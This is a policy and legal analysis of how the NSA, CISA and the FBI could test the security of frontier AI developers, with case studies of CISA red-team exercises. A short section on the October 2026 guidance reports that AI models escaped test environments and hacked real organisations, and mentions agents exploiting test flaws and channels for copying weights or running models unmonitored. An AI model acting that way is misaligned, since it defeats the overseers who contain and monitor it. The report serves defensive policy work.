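A company can also qualify through access to non-public Defense Department information. About six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the NSA in mid-2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. They would probably see such information, so Anthropic might qualify even without a contract. The NSA's web page does not specify how much information a company must have, or whether it must hold the information on its own network, so officials would have some discretion to admit a developer.

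A developer with no defence contract and no such information does not qualify, however valuable its models are. This could exclude a company that sells only to consumers, or one that keeps its best model for internal research. Eligibility depends on a company's connection to the Defense Department, which is a poor guide to how much a foreign state wants the company's model weights.

NSPM-11 could remove that obstacle. The White House offered "technical support similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", and "similar to" implies that recipients need not belong to the defense industrial base. The memorandum also does not require recipients to have a contract. A developer with a defense contract would gain much less from this wording because it can enroll today.

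Funding could be a problem. The Defense Department funds the current services to protect its own information, and a developer with no defence work holds no such information. NSPM-11 added no funds, so the NSA would have to find a budget it could lawfully use.

The memorandum also does not specify what "similar" support would include. The NSA could meet the description by offering developers the four existing services. Most of these would duplicate tools that a company with a large security team already has. The intelligence would be the exception, because no commercial supplier can sell what the NSA learns by intercepting foreign communications.

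### Access to models and work on defences

Most of the NSA's known dealings with frontier developers concern access to their models, not the companies' own security.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an August 2026 conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that Kosiba described "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially frontier developers. He did not name the companies or disclose whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

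As Defense One pointed out, "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test classified networks. A copy on government computers would create another place where someone could steal the weights, and the NSA would share responsibility for protecting them. None of these arrangements would require the agency to examine the developer's defences.

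The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos fits this pattern. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was using a version of the model to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later disputed this, saying Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks, according to Defense One (2026). On either account, the government was using a developer's model to test its own security. The engineers at the NSA were there to help the agency use Mythos.

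In May 2026 Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*.

There is less public evidence of work on the companies' own defences. The clearest example is an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued in September 2026, warning that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. The advisory directly helped developers against that threat, but not against break-ins. In its December statement to Axios, the NSA said it was working with the companies to "collectively defend" against foreign spies "while simultaneously advancing research that improves national security", as Lotz reported. The statement does not make clear how much of the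 collaboration is defensive.

Neither the statement nor Kosiba's reported remarks show that a frontier developer has enrolled in the free services or let NSA staff test its defences. The 2024 review names no frontier developer among its examples of partnerships. Such work may still exist without being public, since the center's non-disclosure agreements would keep it private and publishing test results could help attackers.

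## Legal limits on the NSA inside US companies' networks

The NSA may test a frontier developer's commercial network only with permission from the developer and from anyone else who controls the machines. The agency's powers to inspect computers and order changes cover the government's own sensitive systems. Other laws protect people whose messages a tester might see, and a developer cannot waive all of those protections on their behalf.

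### The systems the NSA is responsible for

The NSA's director is also the "National Manager" for national security systems, a role that National Security Directive 42 established in July 1990. On 12 June 2026, President Trump replaced that directive with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which keeps the role.

Within these systems, the director can do most of what a mandatory assessment of a developer would require. The NSA may examine a system for weaknesses that foreign spies could exploit, as long as it first tells the chief information officer of the agency concerned. It also runs a technical centre to "evaluate and certify" security. If a serious threat appears, the director can issue an emergency directive to the head of the agency. The directive may cover a system that a company runs for the agency, but the agency head has to deal with the company.

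The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* defines these systems as those that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on an agency's behalf. They must also hold classified information or serve a purpose such as intelligence, code-making, weapons or military command.

A developer's commercial network normally doesn't meet the first part of the definition, because the company runs it for itself and its customers. The value of the model weights to a foreign state doesn't change this. If a developer runs a model on a classified system for an intelligence agency, the NSA has authority over that system but not over the company's ordinary servers, even if they hold an identical copy of the model. The same applies to cloud companies. The National Law Review lists them among the contractors that NSPM-12 affects when they run such systems for the government.

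The NSA's other main authority is *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. It puts the agency in charge of collecting foreign signals intelligence. The NSA can therefore study foreign hackers who target developers, and intelligence agencies can share what they learn with companies when the law or the president directs them to. The order does not give the NSA power to inspect an American company's defences.

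The NSA's (2022) policy on protecting Americans' information limits the agency's cybersecurity mission to national security systems, the Defense Department and the defense industrial base. Companies in the defense industrial base, and their service providers, get assistance "upon request". For a developer outside that group, the clearest basis for help is the order in NSPM-11 to form partnerships with willing companies. The White House invoked the director's National Manager authorities elsewhere in that memorandum but not in the section on partnerships, so the NSA would need another legal basis for such work.

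Executive Order 12333 allows an intelligence agency to lend expert staff to another federal department if the lending agency's general counsel approves each case. The NSA could therefore work within its legal limits by lending specialists to a test that CISA or the FBI leads under its own authority.

The NSA also has one narrow power to check private facilities. The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022), which reproduces the Defense Department's intelligence rules, allows its staff to survey a company's transmission facilities to see whether foreign spies could intercept the traffic. They must get consent from the official in charge "when practicable", and they may not capture the content of any private transmission. A survey might cover the links between a developer's data centres, but it would not cover an attempt to log in to the server that holds the weights.

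Congress deliberately separated military and civilian computer security. In 1984 a Reagan directive gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including some with sensitive but unclassified information. Critics in Congress feared that a military spy agency would control civilian data. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the agency that is now NIST responsible for setting standards for unclassified federal systems and gave the NSA an advisory role. Congress later replaced the Act but kept the division. Today the Department of Homeland Security oversees the security of most civilian federal systems, and the NSA oversees the security of national security systems. This division concerns government computers, so it gave neither the NSA nor the civilian agencies general authority over private networks.

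### What a company's consent can and cannot do

The main restraints apply to different parts of a test, and a developer's consent affects each one differently.

| Law | What it restricts | What the developer's consent permits | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable government searches | Searches of systems and premises that the developer controls | Other people's private data and property |
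| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Electronic surveillance in the United States for intelligence purposes | Generally, collection of communications to which the developer is a party | Communications between other people |
| Wiretap Act | Interception of messages in transit | Interception where the developer is a party | Messages where neither side has agreed |
| Stored Communications Act | Unauthorised access to stored messages, and disclosure by service providers | Access to the developer's own service | Customers' messages, unless a customer consents or an exception applies |
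| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access to computers without permission | Access within the limits the developer sets | Machines that belong to cloud companies, suppliers or employees |
| Rules on US persons | Collection, storage and sharing of Americans' information by intelligence agencies | Collection of information about the developer | Information about customers and staff who have not agreed |
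| Posse Comitatus Act and related laws | Military enforcement of civilian law | Nothing | The restriction applies whatever the company wants |

In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that under the Fourth Amendment, a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's home. An AI developer is in a similar position with some of the data it stores for others. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that people can keep a Fourth Amendment interest in phone-location records even though a company holds them. How far that reasoning protects conversations with an AI model is still open to argument.

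FISA is a poor tool for a security assessment. Surveillance aimed at someone in the United States normally requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A developer that foreign spies want to steal from is a potential victim, so it would not normally meet that standard. An employee who secretly works for a foreign government could be a lawful target, but watching that person would be a counterintelligence investigation and would reveal little about the company's overall defences.

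The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, exempts "lawfully authorized" protective or intelligence activity by a US intelligence agency. To use this exemption, the NSA needs some other legal authority for the activity. For a test of a developer's commercial network, the obvious source is the owner's permission.

When the NSA needs consent, its own policy requires that consent to be express and in written or electronic form, except in an emergency. An NSA official must approve the agreement before staff collect or search anything.

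The rules also affect how a red team can imitate an insider. Under Executive Order 12333, people acting for an intelligence agency generally may not join an American organisation without disclosing their affiliation to its "appropriate officials". An NSA tester could take a job at a developer under a false name without the security staff knowing, as long as a few senior executives knew. The order also limits physical break-ins. It bars intelligence agencies other than the FBI from searching premises in the United States without consent, with narrow exceptions for the military services and the CIA.

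One person's consent occasionally covers bystanders. For example, approved government teams may sweep a building for hidden listening devices if the official in charge agrees, even though their equipment may pick up other people's communications. The rules allow this only where getting those people's consent is not reasonable, and restrict what the team may keep. Congress has made no equally clear exception for red teams that come across customers' data.

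The limits on military help to police have less effect on a voluntary test. Congress wrote the Posse Comitatus Act for the armed services, and lawyers could argue about how it applies to the NSA's civilian staff. In any case, a team that looks for weaknesses at a company's request is not enforcing the law. The legal problem would be serious if military personnel searched a developer's offices for evidence of violations that a regulator planned to punish.

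### An example in a commercial cloud

Suppose a developer rents servers from a cloud company. The developer keeps the weights of an unreleased model in one storage area and customers' conversations in another. An NSA team wants to find out whether an intruder could copy the weights.

Before the test begins, the developer signs an agreement. It should name the accounts, software and offices that the testing team may attack, set dates, identify someone who can stop the test, and forbid the team from taking the model weights away. The rules on US persons were not written to protect trade secrets, so the developer would have to rely mainly on the agreement to prevent the NSA from keeping a copy of the weights.

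Any test that affects the cloud company's own systems needs that company's consent. A developer can usually authorise tests of its own account, but not attacks on the software that separates one customer from another, because it has no right to put other customers at risk. Without the cloud company's permission, the team would have to leave out this shared software, which a capable state would probably attack. The cloud company cannot consent on the developer's behalf either, so the team needs permission from both.

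Next, the team sends deceptive emails to employees and tries to steal their passwords. The developer can authorise this on work accounts, especially if staff have agreed to monitoring as a condition of use, but it cannot authorise the team to break into an engineer's personal phone or home email. A real spy would ignore this limit, so a lawful test understates the danger unless some employees volunteer their own devices.

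Once inside the network, the team might capture traffic to look for passwords. The Wiretap Act applies to this step because the traffic could include customers' messages. It is safer to use test accounts and artificial traffic, or to let the developer's staff capture the data and remove private content before the NSA sees it.

The team then reaches the two storage areas. It can retrieve a harmless marker file that the developer has placed beside the weights, which proves that it could have copied them. It could do the same for the conversations by retrieving invented ones that the developer has put in a separate area with identical protections, so that nobody from the government needs to open a real one.

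If the team wanted access to real user conversations, the developer's consent might not be enough. The developer could argue that it is the recipient of what users type to its model, so its consent satisfies both the Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act. This argument is weaker when users reach the model through another company's product and have never dealt with the developer. Terms of service might permit disclosing conversations for security purposes, but few users would expect that to include sharing them with an intelligence agency.

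How the NSA organises the test partly determines what information it may keep. The Defense Department's rules on US persons apply if the NSA pays for the test with intelligence funds or lets its intelligence analysts use the results. These rules allow the agency to keep information about the developer that it collected with consent and needs for an authorised mission. If it picks up Americans' conversations by accident, it may generally hold them for up to five years while it decides whether they meet the standard for permanent storage. The director can extend this period by five more years. When the period ends, the agency must delete whatever does not qualify.

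Those limits are generous for material the test never needed. If a developer volunteers information about customers whom the NSA reasonably believes to be foreigners, and Americans' details may be mixed in, the agency can keep it even longer, for up to 25 years, while evaluating it. For large or sensitive collections, the director or a delegate must decide whether to proceed and what extra safeguards to apply. A developer would do better to require immediate deletion in the agreement.

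The developer could not entirely prevent the findings from reaching the FBI. Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to report possible violations of specified federal criminal laws to the Attorney General. The team might therefore have to report signs of a real foreign intruder, or of an employee selling secrets, even if the company objected. NSA staff may also share Americans' information with another federal agency if they reasonably believe the agency needs it for its lawful work.

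A regulator could qualify on the same grounds. The director or a delegate must approve sharing for purposes outside a list that includes security, cybersecurity and law enforcement. However, there is no general ban on giving regulators the results of a voluntary test. This matters because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on the Super Intelligence Force with the Director of National Intelligence. A developer could ask the NSA to promise confidentiality, but that promise would not override a law requiring disclosure.

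The developer could avoid much of this legal trouble by running the attack itself, with advice and warning signs from the NSA. Customers' data would then never reach the government. But the result would be less independent, because the developer would control both the test and the account of what happened.

### Whether the NSA should have more power at home

The main argument for a larger domestic role is that the NSA has expertise in attacks by states. It also makes little strategic sense for the agency's authority to depend on who runs a server, since spies can steal the same model from a commercial server as from a classified one. Testing only with a company's consent does not solve this, because the company with the worst defences may have the most reason to refuse.

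Collecting separate permissions also takes time, and an intruder can move from a supplier to a cloud company and then to a developer while officials are still doing so. A law that let the NSA test all three at once, under rules set in advance, would allow a more realistic exercise.

Past surveillance abuses support the opponents' case. The Steady State's *Executive Order 12333* traces the present limits to the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate investigation that uncovered domestic spying on civil rights leaders, journalists and protesters. Disputes continued under the later rules. In a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, Senator Russ Feingold said the George W. Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping programme had violated both FISA and Executive Order 12333. He added that the administration apparently believed its conduct had tacitly amended the order.

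That episode matters for AI developers because most of the detailed limits on keeping and sharing information from a test come from an executive order and a Defense Department manual. A president can change the order without Congress. The manual gives customers no rights they could enforce in court, and its limits are disputed. When the department updated it in 2016, critics argued that it still let the NSA eavesdrop on a wide range of online conversations, according to Defense One's *There's a Big Loophole in the Pentagon's Guide to Eavesdropping* (2016). The White House promised in NSPM-11 to respect civil liberties, but the privacy group EPIC dismissed the promise as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

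Supporters can answer that a security test is not surveillance and does not require access to anyone's conversations. In the cloud example, testers could learn most of what the government needs to know by using marker files and invented data. But the NSA's two missions would still conflict, and better privacy rules would not resolve this. A team that found an unknown flaw in widely used software might want to keep it secret for operations abroad, while the developer would want it fixed immediately.

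In *Square Legal Pegs in Round Cyber Holes*, Greer (2010) raised the broader problem of fitting the NSA's work to privacy law, beginning with the principle that a national cybersecurity strategy must respect constitutional and legal rights. For AI developers, the most defensible extension would be a narrow power to test defences, with a ban on reading customers' content, a duty to report flaws to the company, and a civilian agency in charge. The case for letting the NSA monitor developers' networks continuously is much weaker, because the agency would then be watching Americans' conversations on them.

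### What can proceed by consent and what needs a statute

Most of what NSPM-11 offers, including joint exercises on systems the developer controls, can go ahead with the developer's agreement. Help with vetting employees would also require those employees' agreement. Tests that reach into a commercial cloud require the cloud company's permission.

A test required by a defence contract would also rest on the developer's consent. Consent is valid only if it is voluntary, and it becomes easier to challenge as officials apply more pressure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as "voluntary in form" but notes the mechanisms that support it, including benchmarks that the NSA administers. A developer that accepted a network test because officials had threatened unrelated contracts might later argue that it never freely agreed.

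A developer's consent also cannot give the NSA a function or budget that it lacks. The director's power to certify security covers national security systems, so the NSA would need a new legal basis to issue an official certificate for a commercial network, even at the developer's request. It would also need a new legal basis to run a permanent testing programme for companies with no defence connection, unless it could pay for the programme from existing funds.

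Congress would have to pass a law before the NSA could test an unwilling developer, order it to repair what the testers found, or stop it from operating without a certificate. That law would also need to comply with the Fourth Amendment. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected warrantless workplace safety inspections, and in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it held that hotels must have a chance to seek independent review before handing their guest records to police. The Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, but AI development has no comparable history of regulation. A law requiring tests would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it included a warrant procedure or let developers object before testing. It could also bar regulators from using the results, which a private agreement cannot do.

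## What CISA and the FBI can do

CISA can help a frontier developer test its defences if the developer asks. Unlike the NSA's free services, this help does not require a connection to the Defense Department. The FBI can search a company's systems without permission, but it normally needs a court order and must be investigating a crime or a foreign spy. Neither agency can certify that a developer has passed a security test or order a developer to undergo one.

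### Help on request and two narrow subpoenas

Section 652 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*) sets out CISA's main duties. The director must give technical assistance to owners and operators of critical infrastructure "upon request". Section 659 (*National cybersecurity and communications integration center*) is broader and lets CISA advise any organisation outside the federal government, hunt for intruders on its network and help it recover from an attack. A third provision, *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*, adds warnings and crisis support for private companies that run "critical information systems".

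A developer could get help from CISA today, before any decision to designate frontier AI as critical infrastructure, but it could not require CISA to provide it. Section 659 gives CISA "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom it assists, and helping one company does not entitle its competitors to the same help.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees CISA, is also responsible for "comprehensive assessments of the vulnerabilities" of critical infrastructure, including how likely an attack is to succeed. This duty could cover a security assessment of an AI developer, but Congress did not include a right to enter a company's network. In 2014 and 2021 laws, Congress added that companies do not have to ask for CISA's help or follow its recommendations, and that neither law gave the department new power to set security standards for private infrastructure.

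CISA has much more power over the government's own computers than over those of Anthropic or OpenAI, for which it cannot set patching deadlines. In June 2026, it gave civilian agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

CISA can issue a subpoena under section 659 when it finds a vulnerable device on the internet but cannot tell who owns it, and the flaw appears to affect critical infrastructure. It can, for example, make an internet provider identify the customer. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems. CISA must notify the owner within seven days of getting the information and explain that responding is voluntary. This power is almost useless for assessing a frontier developer, because CISA already knows who the developer is and cannot use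 the subpoena to get its security records.

A separate incident-reporting law in the U.S. Code gives CISA another subpoena power, which would apply after an attack. CISA can ask a "covered entity" about a suspected incident and issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. But CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put the reporting duty into effect, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026. Whether frontier developers are covered will depend partly on the rule's final text.

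Congress has given CISA inspection powers in one industry. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, high-risk chemical plants had to submit vulnerability assessments and security plans, and CISA inspectors visited to check them. Congress let that authority expire in July 2023. A mandatory programme for AI developers could follow the same design but would need its own law.

### Free assessments and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

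CISA has long offered free assessments to governments and critical infrastructure operators. In the simplest kind, CISA scans an organisation's internet-facing systems for known flaws and sends regular reports. In a more thorough kind, a CISA team tries to break into the network, often by sending deceptive emails to staff, and then recommends fixes. CISA and the Coast Guard carried out 143 of these "risk and vulnerability assessments" in the 2023 fiscal year, across many industries. Organisations apply on a service request form, for which CISA cites section 659 of the U.S. Code.

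A frontier developer with a large security team probably runs similar scans itself. An outside team might still find an exposed server or a weak password that employees overlooked. CISA's longer red-team exercises are closer to the testing a developer would need to prepare for attacks by a foreign state.

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to share information and plan responses with other agencies and private companies. In January 2025 the collaborative published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, after two exercises in which about 150 specialists from government and industry worked through AI security incidents. The playbook gives AI companies checklists for voluntarily reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains how CISA handles the reports. It would help a developer warn others about an intruder it had already detected, but it does not test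 the developer's ability to detect intruders.

### The October 2026 guidance

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reported. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on this problem. It recommends giving an AI agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections and having a way to stop it quickly. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the test environment, and executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

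The agencies also tell developers to look closely at any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run the model without monitoring. Closing those channels would hinder spies as well.

The guidance also recommends that developers have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, and that they work with external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reported criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established security firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. An outside auditor could check how well this monitoring works. But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer can choose a sympathetic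 auditor or none.

### The FBI's role

The FBI is the main agency for catching foreign spies inside the United States. Its agents may learn before a developer does that a foreign intelligence service has approached the developer's engineers. They can warn the company and brief its staff on how spies recruit people, although they may have to keep some details secret. These warnings and briefings could be especially useful against insiders, whom a network test can easily miss.

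The FBI also runs InfraGard, a partnership begun in 1996 that briefs vetted members from businesses and other organisations on threats to infrastructure. In December 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a hacker had joined by posing as the chief executive of a financial company and had obtained contact details for more than 80,000 members. InfraGard is therefore better suited to general warnings, and a developer would be unwise to discuss its own weaknesses there.

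Criminal investigations often start after the damage is done. In March 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets, alleging that the employee had uploaded more than 500 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. Such a prosecution may deter other employees, but it cannot recover an idea that a competitor has already learned.

The FBI can access private computers without the owners' consent if it has a warrant. In April 2021 a federal court let it remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American email servers without telling the owners beforehand. Agents deleted the tools but did not patch the flaws that had let the hackers in.

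The FBI's power to search a company under a criminal warrant would not support a programme of security assessments. To get a warrant, the FBI needs probable cause to believe it will find evidence of a crime, and guarding model weights badly is not normally a crime. The FBI also does not certify companies' defences, and agents carrying out a search would be collecting evidence for a case rather than judging whether the company meets a security standard.

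### The distillation advisory

The FBI, CISA and the NSA worked together on the September 2026 advisory about distillation by Chinese companies, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

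A joint advisory can combine the NSA's foreign intelligence with what the FBI learns from American victims, and CISA can circulate it widely. The advisory gives developers an official account of the threat, which they can use, for instance, to decide which customers to investigate, but it does not require them to change anything.

Distillation is harder to prosecute than the theft of model weights. It is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillers query the models through customer accounts, so developers hold much of the evidence, and the agencies depend on their willingness to share it.

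### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to make companies more willing to share evidence of attacks. The Act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts the information from public disclosure laws.

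Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder has used a stolen password to reach servers near its model weights. It could send the intruder's IP addresses and methods to CISA and rival developers, but would first have to remove any personal information it knew to be unrelated to the threat. Customers could not sue the developer merely for sharing this information, and a journalist could not obtain it through a freedom of information request. Regulators generally could not use it to take action against the developer's lawful activities.

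To receive the liability protection, a company that reports a threat to the government generally also has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA runs. An initial report sent only to the NSA would normally not be protected.

The Act covers much less information than a full security assessment would produce. A software flaw can count as a threat indicator, but staff vetting records and building plans would not normally qualify. The Act also does not protect a developer from claims that its own carelessness caused a breach.

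Distillation is a less certain case. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he still wanted Congress to add distillation attacks. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that experts worry that uncertainty over liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools.

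The Act may soon expire. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

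The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won the Senate in November and take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The change in control could end the deadlock, but only after the December deadline.

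If the Act lapses again, companies can still share information, but its protections will not cover new sharing. Daniel had not seen "too much change" among companies that already share, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged others from starting. A young AI company with cautious lawyers might well wait to start sharing.

### CISA or the NSA as lead assessor

| | CISA | NSA | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
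| Companies it can help | Any, at its own discretion | Defence suppliers, and "willing" AI developers under NSPM-11 | Targets and victims of crime or espionage |
| Special knowledge | Attacks on civilian networks and infrastructure | Foreign states' hacking methods | Spies, insiders and criminals in the United States |
| Power over a commercial network without consent | Narrow subpoenas for information | No general power to test it | Searches with court approval |
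| Possible conflict with the developer | Its advice could later shape regulation | It may want to keep a software flaw secret | It may want evidence preserved before repairs begin |

CISA has the clearer legal basis for leading a voluntary assessment. Its statutes already cover private companies, including those that sell nothing to the military. CISA does not collect foreign signals intelligence, so developers and their customers would have less reason to fear that a test was cover for surveillance. The 2015 Act also gives companies a reason to report threats through CISA.

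The NSA's advantage is its knowledge of how foreign states attack. CISA could draw on some of that knowledge, because the U.S. Code allows the NSA and the FBI to lend staff to CISA for "analytic functions and related duties". This wording clearly covers studying threat reports, but it may not cover breaking into a company's network. Executive Order 12333 offers another way to lend NSA experts.

CISA's weak position in Washington is a bigger problem. Daniel said the agency was issuing fewer alerts and blamed cuts to staff and funding, and the White House has asked Congress for deeper cuts. NSPM-11 gave the security partnerships to the NSA and others and named no role for CISA. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the Super Intelligence Force. Yet Trump had said the group would coordinate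 the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure organisations, and coordinating with infrastructure companies is one of CISA's statutory duties. CISA still has some role in the administration's AI work, as it helps test models under Executive Order 14409.

Developers might also doubt that CISA could keep their weaknesses secret. In January 2024 hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans, though CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data. Intelligence agencies have had serious breaches too, so the risk of a breach is a reason to limit what any assessor keeps.

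A developer that wanted help against a foreign state this month would do better to approach the NSA, which has the necessary intelligence and the president's instructions to help. CISA would be the better lead for a permanent programme, with NSA specialists doing the hardest testing and a civilian agency holding the results. CISA would need more staff and White House support to lead the programme, and developers could still refuse to be tested.

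## How a government red team would test a developer, and who would staff it

A thorough government test of one frontier developer would probably take most of a year. The most detailed public example, an exercise CISA ran against a federal civilian agency in 2023, lasted about eight months. At that pace, testing five to eight developers a year would require four to seven red teams. The Pentagon's red teams already have more work than they can handle, and CISA lost red-team staff in 2025.

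### Before the test starts

An assessment has eight steps, and each depends on the one before it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Request or order | A company's request, or a legal order | An agreement to test, with one agency in charge |
| Authorisation | Consent from everyone who controls the machines | Written permission, dates, and a contact who can stop the test |
| Scope | A list of the developer's most valuable systems | Targets, and systems the team must not touch |
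| Choice of attacker | Intelligence on who wants the model weights and how they operate | A profile of the attacker's skills, tools and patience |
| Test | A team and several months | A record of what the team reached and what the defenders noticed |
| Report | Records from both sides | Findings, with repairs in order of urgency |
| Repair | Staff time and management support | Fixed weaknesses, and a list of risks the company accepts |
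| Retest | The list of repairs | Evidence on whether the same attack still works |

CISA did not need the civilian agency's permission, because federal law lets it look for weaknesses in civilian government systems without notice. It has no such power over a private company, so a developer would have to ask for a test. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised under the White House accord to strengthen their internal security controls. This promise gives them a reason to ask for a test, but a company that suspects its defences are poor may not want a test to confirm it.

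Once the owners of the machines have consented, a few employees, whom CISA calls trusted agents, need to know about the test. They pass on urgent findings and can tell the security team whether an alarm comes from the test or a real intruder. If too many people know, the defenders will be unusually alert and the test will make the developer's security look better than it is.

The trusted agents also help set the scope. For a developer, the targets would include the servers that hold weights and training code. The team would probably be barred from customers' conversations, employees' personal devices and any service that could fail under attack. A company could use this step to steer the team away from its weakest systems. Scope can also be too narrow for innocent reasons. CISA notes in advisory AA24-193A, its account of the civilian agency exercise, that regular assessments rarely cover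 the connections between organisations, because of who owns the networks and what their contracts allow. Advanced attackers value those connections, which for a developer would include the links to its cloud provider.

The team then chooses an attacker to imitate. According to Mitch and colleagues, a Pentagon testing programme works with intelligence agencies to build classified reports into its exercises. The choice of attacker limits what the test can show, because a developer that stops a team imitating a criminal gang learns little about how it would fare against a foreign intelligence service.

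### Eight months inside a civilian agency

In early 2023, CISA's team began simulating a state-backed attack on a large, unnamed civilian agency. The team got in twice, once through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw and once through a deceptive email to an employee. It eventually controlled the agency's main Windows network and could reach its most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. It also crossed into the network of another federal organisation.

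The agency's security team did not detect the intrusion for five months. A fault in one of CISA's own tools sent out 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. Later in the first phase, CISA's team behaved like less skilled attackers to see whether anyone would react. CISA eventually told the agency's security team what was happening.

There had been some warning signs. Security software had blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not always check the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the network without the security team knowing. The defenders were also used to internal red teams with familiar methods, and they missed almost everything the new team did differently.

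For the remaining three months, CISA worked with the agency's technical staff and met them every week, but held back details such as file names and addresses so that the staff would learn to find the intrusion themselves. The staff began responding faster and found activity they had previously missed. CISA recommended several layers of defence, stronger barriers between parts of the network, and monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour instead of relying on lists of known threats.

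### Three months at an infrastructure organisation

The second exercise, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A), was requested by a critical infrastructure organisation and took about three months. The team started with no inside knowledge. It sent deceptive emails to 13 people, one of whom ran the attached software, but a security control blocked it. The team then found a way in that an earlier outside security test had apparently left on a web server.

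CISA reported this opening to the organisation at once because a real attacker could easily have used it. The warning spoiled part of the test, since the defenders now knew where to look. They found much of the team's activity on their Linux computers and, over several weeks, cut the team's access there to four machines. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would watch and report the team's activity without blocking it, so that the test could continue.

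The defenders did much worse on the Windows side, where the team took control of a central server about two weeks after getting in and nobody noticed. The team reached several sensitive business systems but never found a route to the devices that run the organisation's physical equipment.

In the final phase, the team staged 13 events that should have provoked a response. In one, it tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. The first attempt failed, probably because a filter blocked it. The second succeeded, and the organisation did not cut off the team's connection until hours later. In a simulated ransomware attack, two of the nine affected employees reported it. These results are approximate because the team could not fully see how the organisation responded and had no neutral referees, known as a white team, to help judge the response.

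CISA recommended better monitoring of network traffic and more training for technical staff. It also criticised the organisation's leaders for accepting the risk of outdated software on a web server after the security team had warned them.

### Report, repair and retest

A red team's report should explain how the team got in and rank the repairs. If the tested organisation agrees, the agency can also publish the lessons without naming it, as CISA did in both cases. Keeping a frontier developer anonymous is harder, because there are so few that competitors might guess which one a report describes. A developer could insist on secrecy, but then other companies would learn nothing.

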